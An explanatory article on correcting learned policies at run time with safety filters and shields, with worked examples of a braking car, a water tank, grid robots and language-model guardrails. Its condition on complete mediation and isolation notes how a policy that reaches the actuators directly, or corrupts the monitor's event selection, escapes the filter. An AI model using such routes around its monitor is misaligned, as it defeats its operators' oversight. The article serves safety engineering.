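# Correcting a learned policy at inference time to satisfy safety constraints

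## The parts of a runtime correction system

Runtime correction keeps a learned controller within set limits while it steers a car, balances a robot or writes text. A separate mechanism, the safety filter, checks each action the controller proposes before it is carried out, passes on the acceptable ones and changes those that would break a limit. This does not require retraining the controller or knowing how it reaches its decisions. Engineers also call the approach run time assurance, runtime enforcement or shielding, and developers of language models use the term guardrails.

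### The loop between policy and environment

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The state is the information needed to predict what happens next, which for a car includes its position and speed and those of nearby vehicles. The action is what the controller chooses, such as an acceleration. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities for drawing one. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and, during training, returns a reward, a number that scores the step. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the change of state as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where x is the state, u the action and w a disturbance such as a gust of wind or an error in the model.

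Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per run. The learned policy, before any correction, is called the base policy. A safety filter adds one step to the loop. It takes the state and the base policy's proposed action and returns an action, often the same one, and only the returned action reaches the environment.

A filter has to judge an action by whether the system can still stay safe afterwards. Suppose a car chooses its acceleration once a second. It is 20 metres from a line it must not cross, moving at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second each second. The base policy, which earns reward for progress, proposes speeding up by 2 metres per second over the next second. The car would then have covered 11 metres and be moving at 12 metres per second. It would need 14.4 metres to stop, but only 9 would remain. It would not yet have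 crossed the line, but no later action could keep it from doing so.

A language model runs in the same loop, producing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action as the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. The policy is the model's probabilities for the next token, as it is in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025). The text version is easier than the car in one respect, because no disturbance affects the transition. But safety is harder to check. You can tell with a tape measure whether the car crossed the line, while judging whether a text is harmful usually takes a second model.

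The step can also be larger than a token. For language-model agents, which issue commands or use websites, *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole string of tokens, such as "steer left", as one action. Its constraint rules out outcomes such as a collision or an overspent budget but does not restrict the wording.

### Why correct at run time

An alternative to runtime correction is to train the policy until it stops proposing bad actions, but it is hard to know when it has stopped, because nobody can tell from a large network's weights what it will do in every state. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that engineers cannot verify even a safe learner beforehand, because its behaviour is often random and is unknown in advance.

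Testing can also miss rare failures. A driving policy that fails on one trip in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-trip test without failing, but a fleet using it for 100,000 trips a day would have about ten failures daily. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the control methods, uses the driving industry's name for such cases, the "long tail". Commercial aviation requires far greater reliability than road tests can show. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites a threshold of one event in a billion flight hours.

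A learned policy changes, and each update would require verifying it again. A filter that treats the policy as unknown avoids this. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the filter gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when the controller changes. Pandya and colleagues used the same guardrail with several language models without access to their weights. Ji and colleagues give the cost of retraining language models and the risk of overfitting as reasons to leave the weights unchanged.

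Training still matters when a filter is used. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that filters do not directly address the problem of finding the best policy that respects the constraint. Their training method bounds the violation with high probability. The bound tightens as the number of trial runs grows, though never below a level set by the bias of the estimates, and their robot experiments do not meet every assumption of the proof. Hobbs and colleagues do not offer runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the controller itself. If a filter has to overrule a poor policy at every step, the system may well stay safe but will get little done.

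### Monitor, fallback policy and intervention rule

Hsu and colleagues divide a safety filter into three parts, a division that papers from 2026 still use. The monitor takes the state and the proposed action and returns a number, and the action passes if that number is zero or more. The fallback policy supplies a safe action when the proposed action fails. The intervention rule determines which action the system executes.

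For the car, the monitor can score a proposed action by taking the distance left after the next second and subtracting the braking distance from the new speed. The fallback policy is full braking, and the simplest intervention rule executes the proposal if its score is zero or more and brakes otherwise. Speeding up scores 9 − 14.4 = −5.4 and fails. Holding speed scores 10 − 10 = 0 and just passes. Full braking scores 12.5 − 2.5 = 10. This monitor needs only a formula. For more complicated systems, Hsu and colleagues distinguish monitors that look up a precomputed function from monitors that simulate the fallback policy from the state the action would produce.

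The monitor must never pass an action from which the fallback policy could not keep the system safe, but it may reject harmless ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the actions that a check can prove safe as a subset of the safe actions. Suppose the car's engineers cautiously assume that its brakes can slow it at 4 m/s² instead of 5. By that estimate, if the car held its speed, it would then need 12.5 metres to stop but have only 10, so the monitor rejects the action. If the brakes can actually deliver 5 m/s² and the base policy was about to brake anyway, the intervention was unnecessary.

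Such errors waste time, and they may also lead operators to disable the system and lose its protection. The F-16 fighter has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls to prevent a crash. In a study that Hobbs and colleagues report, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would likely lead pilots to switch the system off.

Language-model guardrails often lack a fallback policy. Pandya and colleagues criticize most of them for responding to detected problems only by refusing. Adding a recovery policy afterwards may not help, because the monitor has to account for what that policy can do. In their driving simulation, they paired a monitor that looked only one step ahead with a separately trained recovery policy. The share of safe runs hardly rose, because the monitor triggered too late for any recovery to work. A monitor needs a matching fallback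 policy even in a system that never executes the fallback, since the monitor predicts whether that fallback would still succeed.

### Four ways to intervene

**Removing options before the choice.** Suppose the car's base policy speeds up with probability 0.6, holds speed with 0.3 and brakes with 0.1. The filter removes speeding up and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, which gives 0.75 for holding speed and 0.25 for braking. The same arithmetic works on a language model's next-token probabilities. Krasowski and colleagues call this action masking. Könighofer and colleagues call a filter that does this a pre-shield, and one that overwrites a choice already made a post-shield. Masking requires checking every option before the policy chooses, which takes little compute for three accelerations but a lot for a vocabulary of many thousand tokens.

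A filter that **replaces the choice** checks only the proposed action and, if it fails, substitutes another, such as full braking for the car or a random draw from the acceptable actions. Krasowski and colleagues regard a prepared failsafe action as the only feasible option when computing the whole set of acceptable actions takes too long.

A correction system can **move the policy's choice to the nearest acceptable action**. In the example, every acceleration up to zero is acceptable, so the system changes +2 to 0 and the car holds its speed. This stays closer to the policy's choice than full braking would, but it uses up the whole margin, and one second later the car has to brake as hard as it can. The method needs a measure of distance between actions, which discrete actions may not have. For example, it is hard to say which word is nearest to a forbidden one.

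*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) finds that most existing filters either replace the action or move it in this way. A filter can also mix two actions. One filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) blends the policy's command with braking at a fixed ratio when the room the system would have left if it began to brake now falls below a threshold. The blended command needs its own check because whether it passes can depend on the ratio. Mixing +2 and −5 equally gives −1.5, which passes, but four fifths of +2 and one fifth of −5 gives +0.6, which does not.

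**Stopping.** The filter ends the task. For road vehicles, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as reaching a minimal-risk condition in finite time while respecting the constraints along the way. The base policy then cannot act until a person releases it or a stated condition is met, whereas after a single replaced action it proposes again at the next step. A language model stops by refusing or by ending its output. Stopping is safe only when inaction is safe. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to steer as its car nears an obstacle at high speed, and so causes a crash.

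### Hard, probabilistic and expected-cost constraints

All of this presupposes a constraint, and constraints differ in how much they promise.

A hard constraint must hold at every step, for every disturbance within stated bounds. For example, an autonomous car must stay on the highway in any wind up to a given strength. The guarantee applies only within those bounds, so if the engineers assumed a dry road, it may not hold on ice.

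A probabilistic constraint requires the probability of completing the whole run without a failure to be at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which should not damage valuables but may be acceptable if it rarely does. Anyone assessing a claim to meet such a constraint needs to know whether δ applies to the whole run or to each step. If each step has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failure, 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs will contain at least one failure.

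An expected-cost constraint requires the total cost of a run, averaged over many runs, to stay below a budget d. It suits problems where low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones, as with a delivery fleet's electricity bill, but is poorly suited to limits that every run must meet. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station on the energy it has. Suppose the battery holds 50 kilowatt-hours, and nine trips in ten need 40 while the tenth needs 70. The average is 43, which is within the limit, but the car runs out of charge on one trip in ten.

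*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its method's limit on expected cost does not guarantee that every run stays within that limit. Individual runs can vary widely. In a small problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the agent earns one unit of reward and suffers one unit of damage each time it goes left, and the run ends when it goes right. Under an expected-damage limit of c, the optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c). When c = 5, this probability is 5/6 and the average damage is exactly 5, but one run in six has no damage and about 13 per cent have more than 10 units.

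A suitably chosen limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of violation. If each step in violation has a cost of 1 and the expected total is at most 0.01, the probability of any violation is at most 1 per cent. The reverse does not hold, because a policy that violates the constraint in 1 per cent of runs, for 100 steps each time, has an expected total cost of 1. Mestres and colleagues also stress that the two forms are not equivalent.

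A safety filter checks a single run one step at a time, so it is naturally suited to hard constraints. To enforce a budget, it must also track how much has been used. Ji and colleagues do this for text by including the remaining budget in the state and attaching a prohibitive penalty to any answer that exhausts it, so the limit applies to each answer and not just the average.

### Where the idea came from

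Engineers in several fields developed runtime correction separately. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded supervisory control theory, in which a supervisor disables certain events in a system, such as a production line, so that no forbidden sequence can occur. The supervisor removes options before the system chooses among them. Vehicle researchers still use the theory to generate planners that switch to the right fallback mode after a fault. In computer security, Fred Schneider analysed monitors in 2000 that watch a running program and halt it before a forbidden step. According to Könighofer and colleagues, classical enforcement of this kind intervenes only when the next step would break the rule. That may be too late for a learner in a physical environment, as it was for the car that could no longer stop.

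The backup controller comes from aviation. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody has fully verified flies the aircraft, and a switch transfers control to a simpler one when a monitor predicts a violation. The supervised controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

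### The order of work

1. **Write the constraint.** Name the states or outcomes to avoid, the disturbances the system has to withstand, and which of the three kinds of limit applies. Write down too what the filter itself must not do. The requirements for Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third, and Hobbs and colleagues call that order critical to its acceptance. The system must not, for instance, start a recovery during a landing or while refuelling in the air.

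2. **Check that the system can enforce it.** A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, and no filter can save it. The system has to start, and stay, in a safe set: a set of acceptable states from which some available action always keeps it inside the set.

3. **Build the filter.** It helps to settle the fallback policy first, since the monitor has to predict whether that policy will succeed. The intervention rule comes last, and depends on whether the actions are discrete and how much time there is to compute.

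4. **Verify the filter.** The monitor, the fallback policy and the switching logic need checking, along with the sensors and the timing they rely on. Opinions differ on the fallback. Some engineers verify it thoroughly in advance. Others leave it unverified and simulate it at run time, keeping the last trajectory that proved safe.

5. **Fit it to the policy.** If the policy goes on learning behind the filter, decide whether it learns from the action it proposed or from the one the system executed. The choice matters because of action aliasing, in which many different unsafe proposals end in the same safe action and earn the same reward.

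6. **Watch for disagreement.** Log every intervention with its time and size. A rising count may mean that the policy has met situations unlike its training data, or that the monitor is too cautious. A system that has stopped moving with no obstacle in front of it may be in deadlock, with filter and policy cancelling each other out.

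## Conditions under which correction is sound

A safety filter is sound if the constraint holds whatever the base policy proposes. It is permissive if it passes every acceptable proposal unchanged. Either property is easy to get without the other, since a filter that always keeps a car's brakes on is sound and one that approves every proposal is permissive.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions on a function φ(s, a), the action the filter returns when the policy proposes a in state s. φ(s, a) must be safe for every a, and it must equal a whenever a is already safe. The paper calls a filter that meets both conditions perfect, or least-restrictive.

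Computer security uses the same two ideas and calls the second one transparency. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) defines it in terms of the corrected history. If everything the filter has released so far, followed by the new proposal, satisfies the rule, the filter must release the proposal unchanged. After one correction, the system is in a state the base policy did not choose, and the filter judges the next proposal from that state.

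A filter often cannot allow every safe action. Könighofer and colleagues point out that maximally permissive enforcement is undecidable in general for systems that mix continuous motion with switches between modes, meaning no algorithm can compute it in every case. Engineers then settle for a filter that rejects some harmless actions.

### Which rules a filter can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a halting monitor can enforce. Such a monitor has only the steps taken so far and the step about to happen to go on. It can therefore enforce a rule only if three things are true:

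- The rule judges each run by itself.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no continuation can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind are called safety properties. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

A ban on leaking secrets is not a safety property, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have printed had the secret been different. Requirements that every request eventually get an answer or that a car eventually reach its destination are not safety properties either, because the answer or arrival could always come later.

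A monitor that works by halting the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The monitor cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing after the program halts. It can enforce a limit counted in program steps, because halting the program also stops the count.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, turned this into a general test by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A rule is enforceable only if every violation results from a preventable action. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failed attempt, because it can block the login. It cannot enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because that rule is violated by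 a clock tick, which the monitor cannot prevent.

Crossing the line is more like a tick than a login, because momentum alone can carry the car across.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can edit a program's actions as well as halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analysed monitors that suppress actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back the steps of a transaction while reporting to the program that they have been executed, then release them all once the transaction is complete and legal. This lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything at all must eventually run an audit.

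The method fails for actions that cannot be delayed. If a monitor holds back an email, no reply arrives, so the monitor cannot observe what the program would do with one. Motor commands cannot be delayed either, because the car keeps moving while the filter holds them.

Pinisetty and colleagues cover the case closest to the car, in which the filter may not halt, delay or drop anything and has to replace a bad output at once. Such a filter can enforce a rule only if every state that does not yet violate the rule has some next step that also avoids violating it. "Do not cross the line" fails this test. If the car is half a metre from the line and moving towards it at 10 metres per second, it has not yet crossed, but with a decision every 0.1 seconds it will cross before the next one even under full braking. The filter must therefore enforce a stricter rule that also excludes such states, then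 the states that lead unavoidably to them, and so on until no more states need to be excluded. The remaining states form the safe set.

### The safe set and the induction

Let F be the set of failure states. A set Ω that contains no state from F is a safe set if every state in Ω has at least one action that keeps the next state in Ω under any disturbance within the stated bounds. Oh and colleagues take the largest such set and define an action as safe in a given state if it keeps the next state in that set under any such disturbance.

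The largest set is often too hard to compute. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), which is about controlling a body's orientation, uses smaller sets that each have a known control law and lie inside the largest one. The resulting filter is less permissive but still sound.

A car moving at speed v that slows at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If b is 5 m/s², the safe set contains every combination of distance d and speed v for which d is at least v²/10. At 10 m/s, d must be at least 10 metres.

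This set passes the test because full braking leaves the margin, d − v²/10, unchanged. Suppose the car is 10.5 metres from the line at 10 m/s, and the filter decides every 0.1 seconds. If the car held its speed, it would be 9.5 metres away and still need 10 metres to stop, so the filter rejects that action. Under full braking, the car covers 0.975 metres and slows to 9.5 m/s. It then has 9.525 metres left and needs 9.025 to stop, so the margin is still 0.5 metres. The same holds at any speed, so a car that starts with a margin of zero or more can always keep it at zero or more.

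The proof that the filter is sound is an induction over steps:

1. The system starts in Ω.
2. Suppose it is in Ω at step k. By the definition of Ω, some action keeps every possible next state in Ω. If the proposed action does so, the filter passes it. If not, the filter substitutes one that does. Either way the system is in Ω at step k + 1.
3. The system is therefore in Ω at every step, and since Ω contains no failure state, the constraint always holds.

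The proof assumes nothing about how the base policy picks its proposals. They may be random, come from a badly trained policy, or be chosen by an attacker. Oh and colleagues state the result for any sequence of policies that a learning algorithm produces, so it also covers a policy that changes during training.

A filter that checks only whether the next step crosses the line can intervene too late. If the car is 8 metres away at 10 m/s and the policy proposes holding speed, the filter approves because the car will still be 7 metres away a tenth of a second later. But a crash is already unavoidable, since even full braking would take the car over the line at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 8), or about 4.5 m/s. The filter keeps approving until less than a metre is left, when full braking only reduces the crossing speed to about 9.5 m/s. The crash is therefore much worse than if the car had braked at 8 metres.

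The induction also requires bounded disturbances. If engineers model wind with a normal distribution, gusts can be arbitrarily strong, and there may be no action that is safe against all of them. They can cut the distribution off at some strength and accept the small probability of a stronger gust, but the guarantee is then probabilistic.

### Seven conditions to check

The proof applies only when its premises hold. The table shows what happens to the car when some of them are false. The middle column gives the measured distance at which full braking has to start. The last column gives the speed at which the car crosses the line if the filter still starts braking at 10 metres.

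| Situation, measured speed 10 m/s | Braking must start at | Speed at the line |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as modelled | 10 m | 0 m/s |
| Brakes respond 0.2 s late | 12 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Brakes deliver 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Late response and 4 m/s² | 14.5 m | 6.0 m/s |
| True speed is 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 4.6 m/s |
| True distance is 1 m shorter | 11 m | 3.2 m/s |

Anyone building or assessing a filter should check seven things.

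1. The system starts in the safe set. If a driver hands over control 8 metres from the line, the filter has no acceptable action to choose. The check belongs at every moment the filter is switched on or restarts, not only at the start of a trip. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), filters that rely on a precomputed set usually give no guarantee of recovery once the state is outside it. The filter proposed there does steer the state back gradually, if the set meets a stronger condition. That is useful for a motor that has run slightly too hot, but no help if leaving the set means hitting someone.

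2. The model's error bound is true. A filter that assumes 5 m/s² is unsound on a wet road where the brakes deliver 4. Assuming 4 is sound on both wet and dry roads, at the price of the unnecessary interventions described earlier. The bound should come from measurements on the actual vehicle, and the system should compare predicted with actual braking while it runs, because tyres and brakes wear.

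3. Sensing is good enough. If it is not, the filter may apply the right rule to the wrong state. Errors in speed matter more than they seem to, because braking distance grows with the square of speed: a speed 10 per cent above the reading adds 21 per cent to the distance. The filter should act on the worst state consistent with its readings. If speed may be off by 1 m/s and distance by 1 metre, it has to start braking at a measured 13.1 metres. Cameras and learned certificates make such bounds much harder to establish.

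4. The actuators have enough authority. At 8 metres, a filter could calculate that the car needs to slow at 6.25 m/s² and send that command. The brakes would deliver 5, and the car would cross the line. The model of the car may be perfectly accurate here, and the mistake is that the calculation ignored the limit. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, warn that a geometric constraint, such as a distance to keep, does not guarantee that any available input can maintain it.

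5. The computation finishes in time. What counts is the longest delay, since a filter that usually takes 0.05 seconds but occasionally takes 0.2 needs the full 12 metres. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that analyses upcoming actions while the system runs and has no upper limit on its computing time. They consider it suitable only where the agent can wait for an answer without causing harm. A moving car cannot wait, so its filter should always hold an action it has already checked, ready to use if the next check is late.

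6. Every action passes through the filter. The proof says nothing about a throttle command that a parking assistant sends directly to the engine. Schneider calls this requirement complete mediation and adds a second one, isolation: the program must not be able to alter the monitor's variables or rules. Shortcuts can weaken both. To save time, a designer may forward only the events that would change the monitor's state, but a program that corrupts the component selecting those events can then escape the monitor. So although the base policy may propose anything, it must have no other route to the actuators and no access to the filter's code.

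7. The constraint expresses the harm meant. A filter can keep the car behind the line forever and still let it hit a pedestrian who is standing in front of the line. In Schneider's example, the rule against sending messages protects the file only if "send" covers every way the program has of sending one, including obscure ones. Schneider's advice is to test the formal rule by deriving its consequences and trying it on concrete scenarios. With text the problem is worse, because there are computational limits on how well any filter can judge whether an answer is harmful.

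### Two sound filters can leave no action

Schneider found that when several halting monitors watch the same program, together they enforce all of their rules, since any of them can stop the program. This does not hold for filters that have to supply an action.

Suppose the car is 10 metres from the line at 10 m/s, so the first filter requires braking at 5 m/s². A lorry is following closely and can slow at only 3 m/s², so a second filter limits the car's braking to 3 m/s². Each filter is sound for its own constraint and has an action available, but no action satisfies both constraints.

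When the filters run one after the other, their order only determines which constraint fails. If the lorry filter runs last, the car crosses the line at 6.3 m/s, and if the line filter runs last, the lorry hits the car. The designer needs a single safe set for both constraints, because the intersection of two safe sets is not generally a safe set. With braking limited to 3 m/s² from the outset, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop, and a filter that starts braking that far before the line satisfies both constraints.

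Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call constraints compatible in a given state if a single input satisfies all of them. They use the fact that constraints linear in the input are compatible exactly when no weighted sum of them, with weights of zero or more, cancels the input and leaves a false statement. For example, if u is the car's braking, the line requires u − 5 ≥ 0 and the lorry requires 3 − u ≥ 0. Adding the two gives −2 ≥ 0, which is false, so the constraints conflict.

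The paper also identifies a case in which conflict cannot occur. In this case, several quantities each have an upper and a lower limit, there are as many inputs as quantities, and each quantity can be steered separately. The result does not account for limits on the inputs, which real brakes and motors have.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) includes actuator limits. Its filters use control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the boundary of its safe set. When several constraints bound the input along the same direction, they conflict exactly when the largest lower bound exceeds the smallest upper bound. In one example, a simulated point mass could accelerate at up to 2 units in either direction, but at a state inside the set that the filter was supposed to protect, one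 constraint required at least 2.6.

Mousavi and colleagues shrank the set and retuned the filter, and proved that an acceptable input then always exists. Their method also identifies conflicts that tuning cannot remove, which therefore require a redesign.

Leaving a constraint out of the filter can also fail, because the system may then violate that constraint. In an aircraft simulation, a filter that enforced limits on roll rate and sideslip kept both within bounds, but the sideways load reached 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. A filter that enforced all three limits with the same two control surfaces kept the load to 0.00771 g. The proof applies to a simplified linear model, so it does not guarantee this result for the full aircraft.

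*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) gives conditions under which engineers can design each constraint separately, provided that they assume less control authority for each one than the system has. Even then, a controller that optimizes under several constraints can reach points where its optimization problem has no solution.

Corrections can also break other rules. *PoCo*, a language for combining security rules, starts with a case where one rule opens a warning window when a download occurs and another forbids pop-up windows. Unless the system checks the warning against the second rule, the correction causes a violation. The same check should apply to every action a fallback policy supplies.

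A filter must return an action even when no action satisfies every constraint. Schoellig and colleagues describe soft constraints, which permit a violation but add a penalty that grows with its size. For convex problems, a large enough penalty gives the same answer as hard constraints whenever they can all be met, and allows violations only when they cannot. Soft constraints do not make the filter sound, because it can still return an action that violates a constraint. The penalty weights determine which constraint is violated, so designers should choose them deliberately.

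### Stopping is safe only where the stopped state is

In the review by Kim and colleagues, a fallback policy must bring the system to a terminal set within a fixed time, without passing through any unacceptable state, and must then keep it in that set. Many fallback policies end with the system at rest, but this meets the second requirement only if the system stops in a place where nothing will go wrong later.

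Suppose the car is approaching a level crossing at 10 m/s. The tracks begin 7 metres ahead and end 11 metres ahead, where a queue of stationary cars begins. Full braking stops the car after 10 metres, so a filter that only guards against hitting the queue would accept this stop, which leaves a metre to spare. But the car would be standing on the tracks, and braking more gently would only leave it further along them. The terminal set must exclude the tracks, so the filter should have started braking 3 metres earlier.

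Software can also stop at the wrong point. Schneider describes a rule under which a seller who has taken a payment may do nothing except provide the service. A seller that halts right after taking payment obeys this rule, but the customer loses the money. The customer needs a rule that service always follows payment. That rule is not a safety property, so no monitor that works by halting the seller can enforce it.

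## Blocking unsafe actions with shields built from logical rules

The car's safe set came from a formula for braking distance. Few systems have such a formula, but if a finite model describes the system, a program can find the safe set by search. A safety filter built this way is called a shield, and its safety rule can also depend on the order and timing of events.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. Its running example is a hot-water tank whose learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

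### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

1. Write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step", X "at the next step" and F "eventually". The rule that a valve which has just closed stays closed for two more seconds becomes G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). A matching formula covers opening, and G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) cover the water.

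2. Turn the rule into an automaton, a set of states with arrows for events. Its current state records as much of the past as the rule needs. For the valve, six states are enough: open or closed, with two, one or no seconds left to wait. Any event that breaks the rule leads to an error state.

3. Model the environment. The model has to include everything that might happen, but it needs no probabilities. Here an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres per second, and 0 or 1 litre flows out.

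4. Combine the two into a safety game, in which each state pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model. The controller picks actions, and the environment picks any outcome the model permits. The controller wins if play never reaches the error state.

5. Solve the game backwards. Mark the error state as losing, then mark every state in which each available action could lead to a losing state. Repeat until a round adds nothing. The remaining states are the winning region, which is the safe set.

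6. In each winning state, allow exactly those actions that lead to another winning state whatever the environment does.

### A ten-litre tank by hand

The game for the 100-litre tank has 602 states, but a 10-litre tank is small enough to solve on paper. The level must stay between 1 and 9 litres. Each second it rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed. Nine levels and six valve states give 54 states to check.

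| Valve | Seconds left to wait | Losing levels found in round 1 | Added in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 8, 9 | 6, 7 |
| Open | 1 | 8, 9 | none |
| Closed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed | 1 | 1 | none |
| Either | 0 | none | none |

At 8 litres with one second left to wait, an open valve cannot close yet and the level may reach 10, so round 1 marks the state as losing. At 6 litres with two seconds left, the tank is safe for the next second but may then hold 8 litres with one second left, so round 2 marks the 6-litre state as losing too. Round 3 marks no new states, because there is always a safe option when the valve is free to move. In total, 9 of the 54 states are losing.

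The shield for a valve that is free to move follows directly:

| Level | If the valve is closed | If the valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | must open | must stay open |
| 2–3 | either | must stay open |
| 4–7 | must stay closed | either |
| 8–9 | must stay closed | must close |

The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds 4 litres, less than half its capacity, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. For the 100-litre tank, the same calculation rules out opening the valve above 93 litres and closing it below 4, which are the limits Alshiekh and colleagues report.

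They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible under the model. If the model's estimate of the inflow is overcautious, the shield will still intervene unnecessarily.

A model that omits something the environment can do is more dangerous. If the environment does something the model excludes, such as draining 3 litres in a second, the construction counts the game as won and the shield allows every action from then on. The system should therefore include a check for such mismatches and a fallback policy that does not depend on the model.

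### Before or after the choice

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a pre-shield, which limits the policy's options in advance, into a post-shield, which overwrites the policy's choice, and vice versa. The two can therefore enforce the same rules. In practice, a pre-shield needs a policy that accepts a changing list of options, while a post-shield also works with a finished policy that has no information about the shield.

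With a post-shield, the designer also has to decide what replaces a blocked action. For example, a robot's policy might assign probability 0.5 to going north, 0.4 to going east and 0.1 to going west, when only north is unsafe.

| Method | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Remove north, then choose | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Replace north with a fixed action, west | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Replace north with the policy's next preference | 0.9 | 0.1 |

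The basic post-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues replaces each unsafe action with a fixed alternative. In this example, that makes the policy's least likely action its most common one. They propose that the policy rank its actions instead, so the shield can take the first safe one.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings, measuring the reward per episode during training and the time needed to compute each shield.

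In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. For a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent, computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards. In the larger grid, only the robot that submitted rankings of three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route.

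A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Its shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, learners with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it sooner.

The fourth setting was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation and left the score unchanged. The learner used screen images, but the shield used oxygen and depth values taken directly from the simulator, which would not be available on a real submarine.

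### When some risk is unavoidable

These shields block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If a warehouse robot always has some chance of a collision, every state is losing and the method produces no shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) replaced winning and losing with probabilities. Its model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for each action. A program called a model checker computes the risk of each action, which is the probability of a violation within a set number of steps, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards.

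The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action, where δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose three actions carry risks of 1, 2 and 8 per cent. With δ = 1, only the safest passes; with δ = 0.5, the 2 per cent action also passes; and with δ = 0.1, all three do. The designer can change δ during operation without recomputing the risks. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when the system stops making progress and restoring it afterwards.

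The shield always allows the safest action, so the policy always has an action available. But if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk whenever δ is above zero. Adding a fixed allowance to the lowest risk avoids this. A designer can also set an absolute limit, such as 1 per cent, but sometimes no action meets it. In that case, the shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) falls back on the safest action.

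Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead, because over an unlimited run the probability of a violation is often one and errors in the model accumulate. They tested the shield on the game Pac-Man, where the rule was to avoid being caught by a ghost, and counted wins over 300 training games.

| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
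| 9×7, one | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6, two | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10, three | 61 minutes | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25, four | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

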